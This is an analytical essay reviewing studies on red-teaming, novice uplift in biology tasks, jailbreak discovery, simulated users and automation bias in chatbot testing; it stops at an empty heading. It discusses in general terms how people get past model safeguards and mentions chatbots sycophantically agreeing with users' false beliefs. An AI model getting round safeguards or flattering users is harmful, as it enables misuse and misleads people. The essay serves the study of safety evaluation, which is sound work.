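*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of computer-based problems. The problems ranged from multiple-choice questions about virology to coding tasks, and participants spent up to 13 hours on the longest set. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for participants with AI as for those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and a little over 17% with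 AI, or roughly three and a half times as high.

On one virology test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while expert virologists without AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and an expert with the same AI might have done better than either group.

AI gave no advantage on a long virology design task, for which both groups had received the key published paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the paper contained what participants would otherwise have had to search for. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models also make that result harder to interpret. If the explanation is right, much of the uplift on other tasks may have come from help with finding the right material.

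In the trial, almost 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. But "novice" here meant a novice in biology, and some participants had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts for them. Zhang and colleagues describe the most experienced as expert red-teamers. People who already knew how to get around a model's refusals may make up a good part of that 90%.

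The laboratory trial tested hands-on work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note that earlier studies with human participants, including OpenAI's of 2024, had mostly tested written planning and finding information. Their trial brought 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience into a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Five tasks together stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants knew the goal of each task but had to work out the protocol and materials themselves. Seventy-six had the internet. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off, so the trial hardly tested the first step, getting past the safeguards.

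The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the other group's was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

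The more detailed results show some signs of modest help from AI. With AI, 69% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% without it, and the gap was statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session. Participants with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.74 to 2.62. Sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it, and participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

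The two trials are consistent, because AI helped a lot when the task ended with an answer and much less when several weeks of manual work had to follow. The laboratory trial understates how hard the task would be for a real attacker, because the organisers supplied the building, the equipment and the materials.

### When experts' failure is good evidence about novices

A red team's failure is therefore stronger evidence at the second step, completing the task, than at the first, getting past the safeguards. If skilled biologists with an unrestricted model can't complete a dangerous task, an amateur who finds a jailbreak on a forum won't complete it with the same model either, because the jailbreak gives the amateur only the answers the biologists already had. A failure to get past safeguards, however, lasts only until somebody else succeeds and shares the method.

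How long it takes to find a jailbreak depends partly on how hard people try. OpenAI's outside testers spent an average of about twelve hours each on GPT-5. GAO's investigators took up to twelve hours per platform, so a tester given slightly less time might have found nothing. The public has no such limit, and only one of the many people trying has to succeed and post the result. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that for any reply a model has some chance of giving, a long enough prompt exists that will produce it. If so, an expert's failure can show that a jailbreak is hard to find, but not that it is impossible. That difficulty may still be enough to stop a novice working alone.

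The product can also change after testing. All four companies in GAO's tests said they had strengthened their safeguards since the spring, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, pointed out that the investigators had used a paid American account, to which it applies different moderation rules. Gupta and colleagues report that retraining and new filters brought the radiological result below their threshold when they repeated the test. Changes can also make a product less safe. If a company gives a chatbot new tools or replaces the underlying model, its red team's failure to break the earlier version may not hold for the new one.

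Even a finding that novices fail at the second step goes out of date, and the laboratory trial may already have done so. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, describes AI agents that outperformed the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and at laboratory automation. It also describes earlier systems that planned and ran physical experiments by themselves. The novices in Boston in 2025 failed largely at tasks they had to do by hand, so their lack of skill offers no protection if a machine or a commercial laboratory does that work.

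The trials also leave out people with basic university training in biology. The review suggests that they may gain more from AI than complete novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and Gupta and colleagues excluded people with a completed degree in the field. But many biology graduates use chatbots, and they count as ordinary users here because nobody hired them to test anything. A novice trial that finds little uplift may not show how much AI would help them. If an expert red team failed, that result would also apply to these graduates at the second step, which is a good reason to run one alongside the novice trials.

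### Why experts' success can overstate the risk

When an expert red-teamer succeeds, the write-up tends to credit the model with skills the expert supplied. Experts know what to ask for, and they notice when the reply is wrong. In the laboratory trial, models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one of the core tasks. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but they requested the right ones no more often. A molecular biologist given the same replies might have discarded the bad ones and carried on.

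Novices also don't get the best results a model can produce. In the computer study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the model alone scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. Tests by experts who can get a model's best work, or benchmarks that test the model directly, will therefore overestimate what a novice would achieve with it. This gap may not last, because Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and users have fewer chances to make the results worse when a product carries out whole tasks by itself.

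Experts' predictions about novices were also far too high. Before the laboratory trial, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests) estimated how many participants would complete the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had made their own assumptions when deciding how many people to recruit.

| Share completing the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
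|---|---|---|
| Assumed by Hong and colleagues when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters overestimated the success rate by a factor of nearly two for the internet group and about five for the AI group. They expected AI to more than double the success rate. This was only one trial, with nine successes in all, but it is a reason to be cautious when a specialist reads a model's reply and says a beginner could follow it.

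Experts may also succeed against a version of the system that novices never use. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attack that works on a bare model may fail on the finished product, which adds filters and other software. Hong and colleagues had switched off safety classifiers that real attackers would have had to get past, or avoid by finding a model without any.

All of this depends on the harmful task being difficult. ABC News reports that users in Yemen tried to build missiles with one company's model and failed, according to the company. It also reports that, according to the authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. Building a missile takes engineering that a chatbot's answer doesn't supply, but someone who already has a gun needs very little more to carry out a shooting. For that kind of attack, an expert's success in getting a plan from a model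 is a much better guide to what a novice could do.

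## Whether experts and simulated users can stand in for ordinary users

Experts and superforecasters badly overestimated how many novices would complete the core tasks in the laboratory trial. Every chatbot test relies on similar guesses, because a company can't watch the public use a product before release. Someone has to predict what people will type, how they will interpret the replies and what they will do next. Often an expert makes these predictions. Many developers now also use simulated users, which are language models prompted to act as a person in a test.

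### Why experts misjudge beginners

In 1999 Pamela Hinds tested how well people could predict the time a beginner would need to learn simple tasks on a mobile phone, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. According to an account by the online-course company OpenSesame, experts underestimated the time, and the more expert they were, the more they underestimated it. The account does not give the size of the error. Hinds tried asking the experts to recall when they were learning and giving them a list of common beginner difficulties, but neither improved their predictions. The experts divided the tasks into as many steps as the beginners did, so they knew what a beginner had to do, but they misjudged how hard each step would be.

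Thinking back may have failed because memory has a similar bias. *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration* (Roy and Christenfeld, 2007) suggests that people underestimate how long a task will take because they remember earlier tasks as shorter than they were. If an expert took thirty minutes to learn to use a phone but remembers taking ten, that memory won't correct their estimate.

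In *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, Tullis and Feder (2023) studied how the problem developed as people learned. In their first experiment, 131 students went through the same 40 trivia questions three times. After answering each question, they saw the correct answer and estimated what percentage of other participants would know it without having studied it. Tullis and Feder could check these estimates against the results of a separate group of 100 people, who had already answered the questions and got 44% right on average.

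As the students learned the answers, their average estimate moved further from the truth, and they became less able to tell which questions other people would find hard. Both changes were fairly small (standardised effects of 0.28 and 0.34), but the students had only seen 40 facts three times, which is far less exposure than a career in the subject. The second change may be the more serious problem for safety testing. A company could correct for experts who overestimated users by the same amount everywhere, but if experts can't tell which situations will confuse people, they will spend their time testing the wrong ones.

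Experts' errors in judging what beginners will find hard don't seem to come simply from relying too much on their own experience. Tullis and Feder found that students relied on it less as they learned, and that reducing this reliance further didn't make their estimates of difficulty for others more accurate. They argue that learning removes useful clues. Someone who struggles with a question has a reason to think that others will struggle too, but once they know the answer, the question feels easy and they lose that clue. Tullis and Feder also cite earlier studies in which warnings about the bias, instructions to take the other person's perspective, and rewards for accuracy all failed to remove it. If experts lack information, data on real beginners should help them more than being told to try harder.

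Expertise can interfere with an expert's judgment of beginners even when the expert can watch them perform. Larson and Billeter (2017) found evidence in *Adaptation and Fallibility in Experts' Judgments of Novice Performers* that expertise can make competition judges less accurate.

Overestimating beginners makes a product look more vulnerable to deliberate misuse, because novices seem to be abler attackers than they are, but it also makes ordinary use look safer. For example, a pharmacist testing a chatbot may assume that a patient would mention taking a blood thinner, because its importance is obvious to a pharmacist, and so never test what happens when a patient leaves it out.

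### Predicted problems and real ones

Software companies have long faced a similar question about interfaces. In a heuristic evaluation, specialists study an interface and report anything they expect to cause trouble. In a usability test, people like the intended users try to complete tasks while someone watches. Comparing the results shows how well specialists predict the problems users have.

*User Interface Evaluation in the Real World* (Jeffries, Miller and colleagues, 1991) made the comparison on a Hewlett-Packard product before its release. The product let people use the Unix operating system through windows and icons instead of typed commands. Four specialists inspected it over two weeks, alongside their other work. Six regular PC users who didn't know Unix spent about three hours learning the product and two hours on set tasks. Seven raters then scored the severity of every problem,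 including those that two teams of software engineers had found by other methods.

| | Four specialists inspecting | Test with six users |
|---|---|---|
| Problems found | 105 | 31 |
| Among the most severe third | 28 | 18 |
| Among the least severe third | 52 | 2 |
| Person-hours of analysis | 20 | 199 |

The experts found more of the serious problems than the user test did, with about a tenth of the work. But half of what they reported was minor, and no specialist found more than 42 problems, so the result depended on having several specialists. The raters could also recognise reports from the user test by phrases such as "users had trouble", and may have scored those problems as more severe. *Damaged Merchandise?* (Gray and Salzman, 1998) questioned the validity of five influential comparisons, including this one.

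The counts don't show how many of the specialists' 105 problems would have troubled a user. Bailey, in the newsletter *Cool stuff and UX resources*, combined three later studies that compared specialists' predictions with the difficulties users actually had. The studies covered three quite different kinds of product, including a coffee maker. Specialists correctly predicted 36% of the problems and missed 21%, and the other 43% were false alarms.

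Bailey describes the 21% as a share of the problems that users had, but the three figures add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all the problems that specialists predicted or users had. Out of 100 such problems, users had 57. The specialists predicted 36 of those and missed 21, a miss rate of about 37%. They made 79 predictions, of which 43, or 54%, were false alarms.

Some of the false alarms may have been real problems that were too rare to appear in a small test. A problem that affects one person in 20 has about a 74% chance of affecting none of six test users, yet it would affect five million people in a product with 100 million users. A safety team therefore can't dismiss a prediction just because a few volunteers had no trouble. The misses are clearer evidence that the specialists were wrong, because a user had a problem they hadn't foreseen.

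Prediction is probably harder for chatbots than for coffee makers, because people can type anything into a chatbot instead of pressing one of a few buttons, and the reply may change with the wording. But specialists can also try far more prompts on a chatbot than they could try ways of making coffee, so the 37% figure doesn't apply directly to chatbots.

None of these studies tested AI red-teamers. To test them directly, researchers could ask them, before a trial with the public, to predict in writing which failures users would meet and how often, and then count the hits, misses and false alarms. The field tests that Schwartz and colleagues propose could supply the results for comparison. So far the evidence on red-teamers comes mainly from interviews. Most of the practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed saw their job as an open-ended search for bad behaviours, "as many as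 possible", and their risk categories often had little to do with what users expect from a product. Ren and colleagues found that organisations sometimes let a domain expert's view replace the users' own, as with the therapy chatbot. These accounts suggest that many red-teamers aren't asked to predict ordinary use, so nobody knows how well they would do it.

### Medical advice from three chatbots

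Testers can try to avoid guessing about users by giving the model a complete description of a problem, having an expert check the answer, and assuming that users will get much the same benefit. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios that could arise at home and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants read a scenario as though it were happening to them, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Most did this for two scenarios.

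Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups had a chatbot, running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant an internet search or what they already knew. Each group produced 600 answers.

Given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group was better at naming conditions than participants using the models, with odds of success 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). In choosing a course of action, the control group did not differ significantly from any of the chatbot groups.

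For safety, choosing the right course of action matters more than naming the illness, since a person who calls an ambulance for the wrong reason still gets to hospital. The chatbots neither improved that choice nor did detectable harm, although an expert who had seen only the models' own answers would have expected a clear benefit. All the groups tended to underestimate the urgency of the situation.

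The conversations show where the benefit went. Bean and colleagues searched each one for the conditions the chatbot had mentioned.

| Share of cases in which a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot's side of the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

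On average, the rate fell by about 26 percentage points from the first row to the second, and by at least 34 more from the second to the third. The larger loss came after the chatbot had already said something correct, so a tester who graded only the replies would have counted many of these conversations as successes.

Part of the first loss came from people leaving out information. Bean and colleagues closely read a sample of 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the user began with only some of the important information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Several people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the chatbot's likely replies. Doctors are trained to draw out details that a patient doesn't know are important, but these chatbots often failed to do so.

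The chatbots also made mistakes. Twice they began with a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user gave more details. In one conversation, a chatbot gave a British participant both part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number. In the most worrying case, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One reply recommended emergency care, and the other recommended lying down in a dark room. A tester who happened to use the first person's wording would have passed the model.

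The later loss came when participants chose among the chatbot's suggestions. A chatbot mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists were shorter, averaging 1.33 conditions, but only slightly more accurate, at 38.7%, so participants had little idea which suggestions to discard. Two people seem to have judged by the chatbot's manner, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Some participants did steer the conversation away from an error.

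The trial has limits that could bias the results in either direction. Participants earned £2.25 and weren't ill. A person with a real headache might take more care over the conversation, but might also be too frightened or in too much pain to describe their symptoms well. Real patients also have to notice their own symptoms, while participants were given theirs in writing. The scenarios covered common conditions, and people may need a chatbot's help more with rare ones.

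The models are also old, since participants used them between August and October 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical exams but leave open whether the public would benefit. A model that asks more questions could reduce the first loss, and one that explains clearly which possibility matters most could reduce the second, but neither improvement would necessarily raise the model's exam score.

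### What exams and simulated patients predicted

Bean and colleagues also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They picked 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a widely used collection of medical exam questions. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for humans. But a model's score on the questions for a scenario was largely unrelated to how well people using that model did on the scenario. In several cases a model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered correctly.

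A simulated patient seems more promising, because it has to hold a conversation. Bean and colleagues had a language model play each patient, consult one of the three chatbots and then answer the same two questions, across 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and chose the right action 57.3% of the time.

A simulation that overestimates people's success could still be useful if it showed which scenarios were hardest for them. Simulated patients' scores predicted real people's scores only weakly for choosing a course of action, and not at all for naming conditions. When simulated patients using GPT-4o scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only about three points higher on their choice of action. The figure was about the same for Llama 3 and lower for Command R+. Simulated patients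 also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one. A company running this test would have seen certain success or certain failure in scenarios where real people's results were mixed.

### Customers who are too easy to help

Simulated patients consulting models from 2024 are only one case. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a test in which a customer-service agent changes flights or handles shop orders while a language model plays the customer. People took over the customer's role on all 165 tasks, and the agent was always GPT-5.2.

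The simulated customers wrote differently from the people. These are some of the figures for GPT-4o in the customer's role:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers often put a name, e-mail address, order number and date into one message, where a person might just ask for help with a return. When something went wrong, they were more likely to politely suggest that the agent try something else, and less likely to complain that the situation was ridiculous. These habits make the agent's work easier. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and as many as 77.8% with simulated ones. A company that relied on the simulator with the highest completion rate would expect about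 22 failures per 100 tasks, when its customers would have about 36.

More capable models weren't reliably better at acting like people. On an index of similarity to human customers, different groups of people scored 92.7 out of 100 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, ahead of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Four models trained to imitate people scored lower still. The agent succeeded less often with those four than with humans, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following their instructions, so a low success rate doesn't prove that a simulation is realistic. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

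Simulators were also poor judges. After reading the same conversations, GPT-5.1 rated the agent much higher than people did on how human it seemed and on willingness to use it again. The results of the benchmark's automatic check, which tests whether the agent left the database in the right state, also often differed from customers' judgments. Customers rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Comparing humans and simulators is still fair because the same check scored both, but the 63.6% doesn't measure how many customers were satisfied.

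The 451 people were also playing a role, since they were following instructions and were not actually trying to catch a flight. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured how much a simulator differs from people acting as customers, and real customers may differ from both.

### Whose behaviour the simulator copies

An average can also hide errors that cancel out. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They set the levels by how many times in five attempts a GPT-4o agent succeeded with a simulated customer, from zero to five, so the simulated success rate averaged 50% by design. With people in the United States as customers, it was 45.2%, which looks close.

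On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated attempts, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people. Averaged over the six levels of simulated success, the gap was 15.1 percentage points. Some of this gap is likely due to chance. An agent that succeeds at a task one time in five will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks in the hardest group were probably easier than they looked. The size of the gap also depended on who the people were, which is harder to explain by chance.

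| US participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated rate |
|---|---|---|
| White speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Black speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

The difference in success rates remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the smaller group had only 22 people. Because the researchers selected participants by both race and dialect, the study can't show that dialect alone was responsible. Among people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States, differences in success rates between countries weren't statistically significant, but the simulation matched Indian participants less closely than it matched speakers of Standard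 American English.

A company that tested only with simulated customers could therefore release an agent that works noticeably worse for some users and see no sign of this in its results. Even the overall success rate depends on which model plays the customer. Across all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who upgraded the simulator between two rounds of testing could easily mistake that difference for an improvement in the agent. Seshadri and colleagues note that the newer model may also have seen the benchmark during training.

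### How simulated users argue

A simulator could have the right tone and still react to the wrong things. In November 2026, Huang tested this in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, using real ChatGPT conversations from the public collection WildChat. Huang used language models to find replies in which the assistant clearly disagreed or agreed with a position the user had stated. A simulator then read each conversation through that reply and wrote the user's next message, which Huang compared with the real user's message.

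Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after the assistant disagreed with them and 8.2% after it agreed. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It responded much more strongly to whether the assistant was right.

| The assistant's position | Real users who pushed back | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees with the user, judged correct | 19% | 21% |
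| Disagrees with the user, judged incorrect | 24% | 49% |
| Agrees with the user, judged correct | 7% | 16% |
| Agrees with the user, judged incorrect | 12% | 58% |

The last row covers replies in which a sycophantic chatbot agrees with a user's false belief. About one real user in eight objected, but the simulator objected more than half the time, even though it was supposed to hold the belief itself. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees it happen. The real user repeated the argument, while the simulator explained what was wrong with it. In a long test conversation, corrections like that could bring a flattering model back to the facts when no real user would have done so. The test would then understate how likely the model is to reinforce a false belief.

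Huang compares this to the curse of knowledge, because the simulator behaves like an expert checking facts instead of a person defending an opinion. When Huang told Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, Luna contradicted its own supposed beliefs less often. But it disputed the assistant's mistaken objections about as often as before (52.0% of the time, down from 53.7%), which suggests that excess knowledge isn't the whole explanation. Showing Luna real users' replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to theirs, but it still didn't respond to disagreement as they did.

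Other simulators came closer to real users. On a smaller set of conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back 43.4% of the time after the assistant disagreed and 23.6% after it agreed, compared with 21.2% and 9.4% for real users. It was more sensitive than Luna to whether the assistant agreed, but pushed back about twice as often as people do. Huang concludes that researchers should measure this sensitivity for each simulator rather than assume it.

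The exact figures should be treated with some caution because language models judged both whether a message counted as pushback and whether the assistant was correct, and the main judge came from the same family as Luna. A second model's judgements of correctness agreed only moderately with the first's. Using those judgements, real users also pushed back more when the assistant wrongly disagreed with them (27% against 14%), though Luna still did so much more often. The comparison also leaves out people who stopped replying, which real users did more often after a disagreement and simulators rarely do. A simulator that keeps talking doesn't show what people might do after giving up on a bad answer, such as acting on that answer or looking for help elsewhere.

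Simulators sometimes reproduce an effect seen in people. Huang cites a 2026 study by Kirk and colleagues in which people and their simulated twins responded similarly to personalised models. Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulators for fast, broad comparisons between agents, provided that people then repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area of use. If the agents rank differently with people, the company shouldn't rely on the simulated ranking. When a company only needs to know how a new model would reply to the kinds of messages people already send, it can replay real conversations instead of simulating users.

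## Whether expertise protects people from trusting a machine too much

In Huang's comparison, only about one real user in eight objected when ChatGPT wrongly agreed with them. Some of the others may not have cared, but some probably believed the reply. An expert might have noticed the error, but if experts are as easily misled as everyone else, a red-teamer who finds nothing wrong with a reply may have wrongly believed it.

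### Too much trust and too little

Trust in a machine is calibrated when it matches the machine's reliability, which can vary by task. If a chatbot is nearly always right about spelling but often wrong about drug doses, calibrated trust is high for spelling and very low for doses. People can also trust a machine too little. Researchers call one form of this the "cry wolf" effect. For example, older people might ignore a disaster alert after receiving a false one.

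Slides from the National Academies distinguish trust, an attitude, from dependence, a behavior. The two are often only weakly correlated, so a company that asks users whether they trust its chatbot learns little about how many would act on a wrong answer.

Over-trust takes two overlapping forms. Automation complacency means checking a machine too little because it usually works. Automation bias means following its wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

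Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, showed members of the public photographs of moles together with an AI system's diagnosis. The system labelled one noncancerous mole as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and a language model explained the label by pointing out that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, so the explanation sounded plausible to people with no medical training, and it misled them into following the wrong advice.

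An experiment led from the University of Nottingham shows how people miss what a machine doesn't flag. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports that ten mammogram readers examined cases without help, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The tool had missed the cancer in 14 of the 60 test cases. The readers caught a median of 71% of those cancers when working alone, but only 39% with the tool. *Automation bias in action*, an abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues on what appears to be the same experiment, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years.

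Eye-tracking showed that readers looked at the missed cancers slightly less often with the tool, at 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That change is small for such a large fall in accuracy, so they may have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them. The readers didn't always follow the tool. Where it marked healthy tissue, they correctly cleared 39% of cases, up from 21% without it. Everyone read without the tool first, so other differences between the two rounds may explain some of these changes.

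### What the older research concluded

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on various kinds of automation and concluded that complacency arises when someone is doing several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. For example, a pilot who is busy on the radio has less attention left for checking the autopilot.

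Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which also affected teams. They attribute both problems largely to attention. If they are right, someone who knows a subject well can still miss an error because they aren't looking for one.

The review shows that experts can also trust a machine too much, but not that they are as vulnerable as beginners. To find out how much expertise helps, researchers have to give the same wrong advice to people with different levels of expertise.

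### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms and assigned them to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the system some credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

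| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

All three groups were about equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a test with only correct suggestions would have shown almost no benefit from experience. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group did much better than the others but still chose the wrong category more than half the time. Moderate experience gave hardly any protection. Dratsch was surprised that the suggestions affected even highly experienced radiologists, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

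The very experienced group had only five radiologists. The table also compares cases where the AI's suggestion was right with cases where it was wrong, rather than the same cases with and without AI, so some of the fall could come from harder images. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated, which makes the figures a poor forecast for any real product.

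Two other studies found that experience gave more protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) with and without AI. Where the AI's finding was false, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI but only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology residents received risk estimates from a language model, some of them wrong. Misleading estimates nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on malignant cases, while advanced residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation largely kept theirs.

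These studies are small, and some research conflicts with them. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), which covers 45 studies, reports that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI than inexperienced ones, though the results are inconsistent. Overall, knowledge of the subject seems to reduce automation bias, but how much varies a good deal with the task.

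### Doctors and the public

Even an inexperienced radiologist knows far more medicine than most chatbot users. Xu and colleagues included 623 people without medical training, who judged whether each of 12 images showed melanoma or an ordinary mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its answer and confidence level, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or a language model's explanation.

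With AI, the public's average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Explanations by the language model made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. Explained answers raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong, compared with 8.6 and 14.6 points for answers alone. If people kept relying on explained answers to the same degree, the AI would have to be right about 61% of the time for the gains to balance the losses (0.61 × 13.4 ≈ 0.39 × 21.1). The AI in this study was right more often than that, so average accuracy improved even though people made more errors when the AI was wrong.

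In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, and wrong AI suggestions barely affected their accuracy. According to Xu, quoted in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026), this is because a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert may use the same AI explanation to form an opinion.

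That is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time, so bad advice couldn't make them much worse. Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, because they considered the two original tasks not directly comparable. After adjustment for other differences, the share of "deferential" participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). But Xu and colleagues counted people as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. A student who couldn't have diagnosed the images the AI got wrong, even without its advice, would therefore count as deferential without having followed the AI.

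Among physicians who received a language model's explanation, the share who deferred to the AI was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis. Ordinary users nearly always see the suggestion before forming their own view, since people often ask a chatbot because they don't have an answer.

Specialists who reject one wrong answer can also be misled by another that is better presented. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

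In 48 cases, the physician started with the right answer and the AI gave the wrong one. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of these cases (64.6%). They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to support it. Chanda and colleagues argue that the physicians weren't deferring indiscriminately, and the 23 of 25 result supports this. However, the numbers are small, and convincing sources weren't assigned at random. Physicians who were already leaning toward the AI's answer may have judged its sources more generously.

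The worrying cases for red teaming are those where a specialist gave up a correct answer after reading the evidence. A red-teamer who did the same would record the AI's reply as accurate, and the company would never hear about the error.

### Knowing how AI fails

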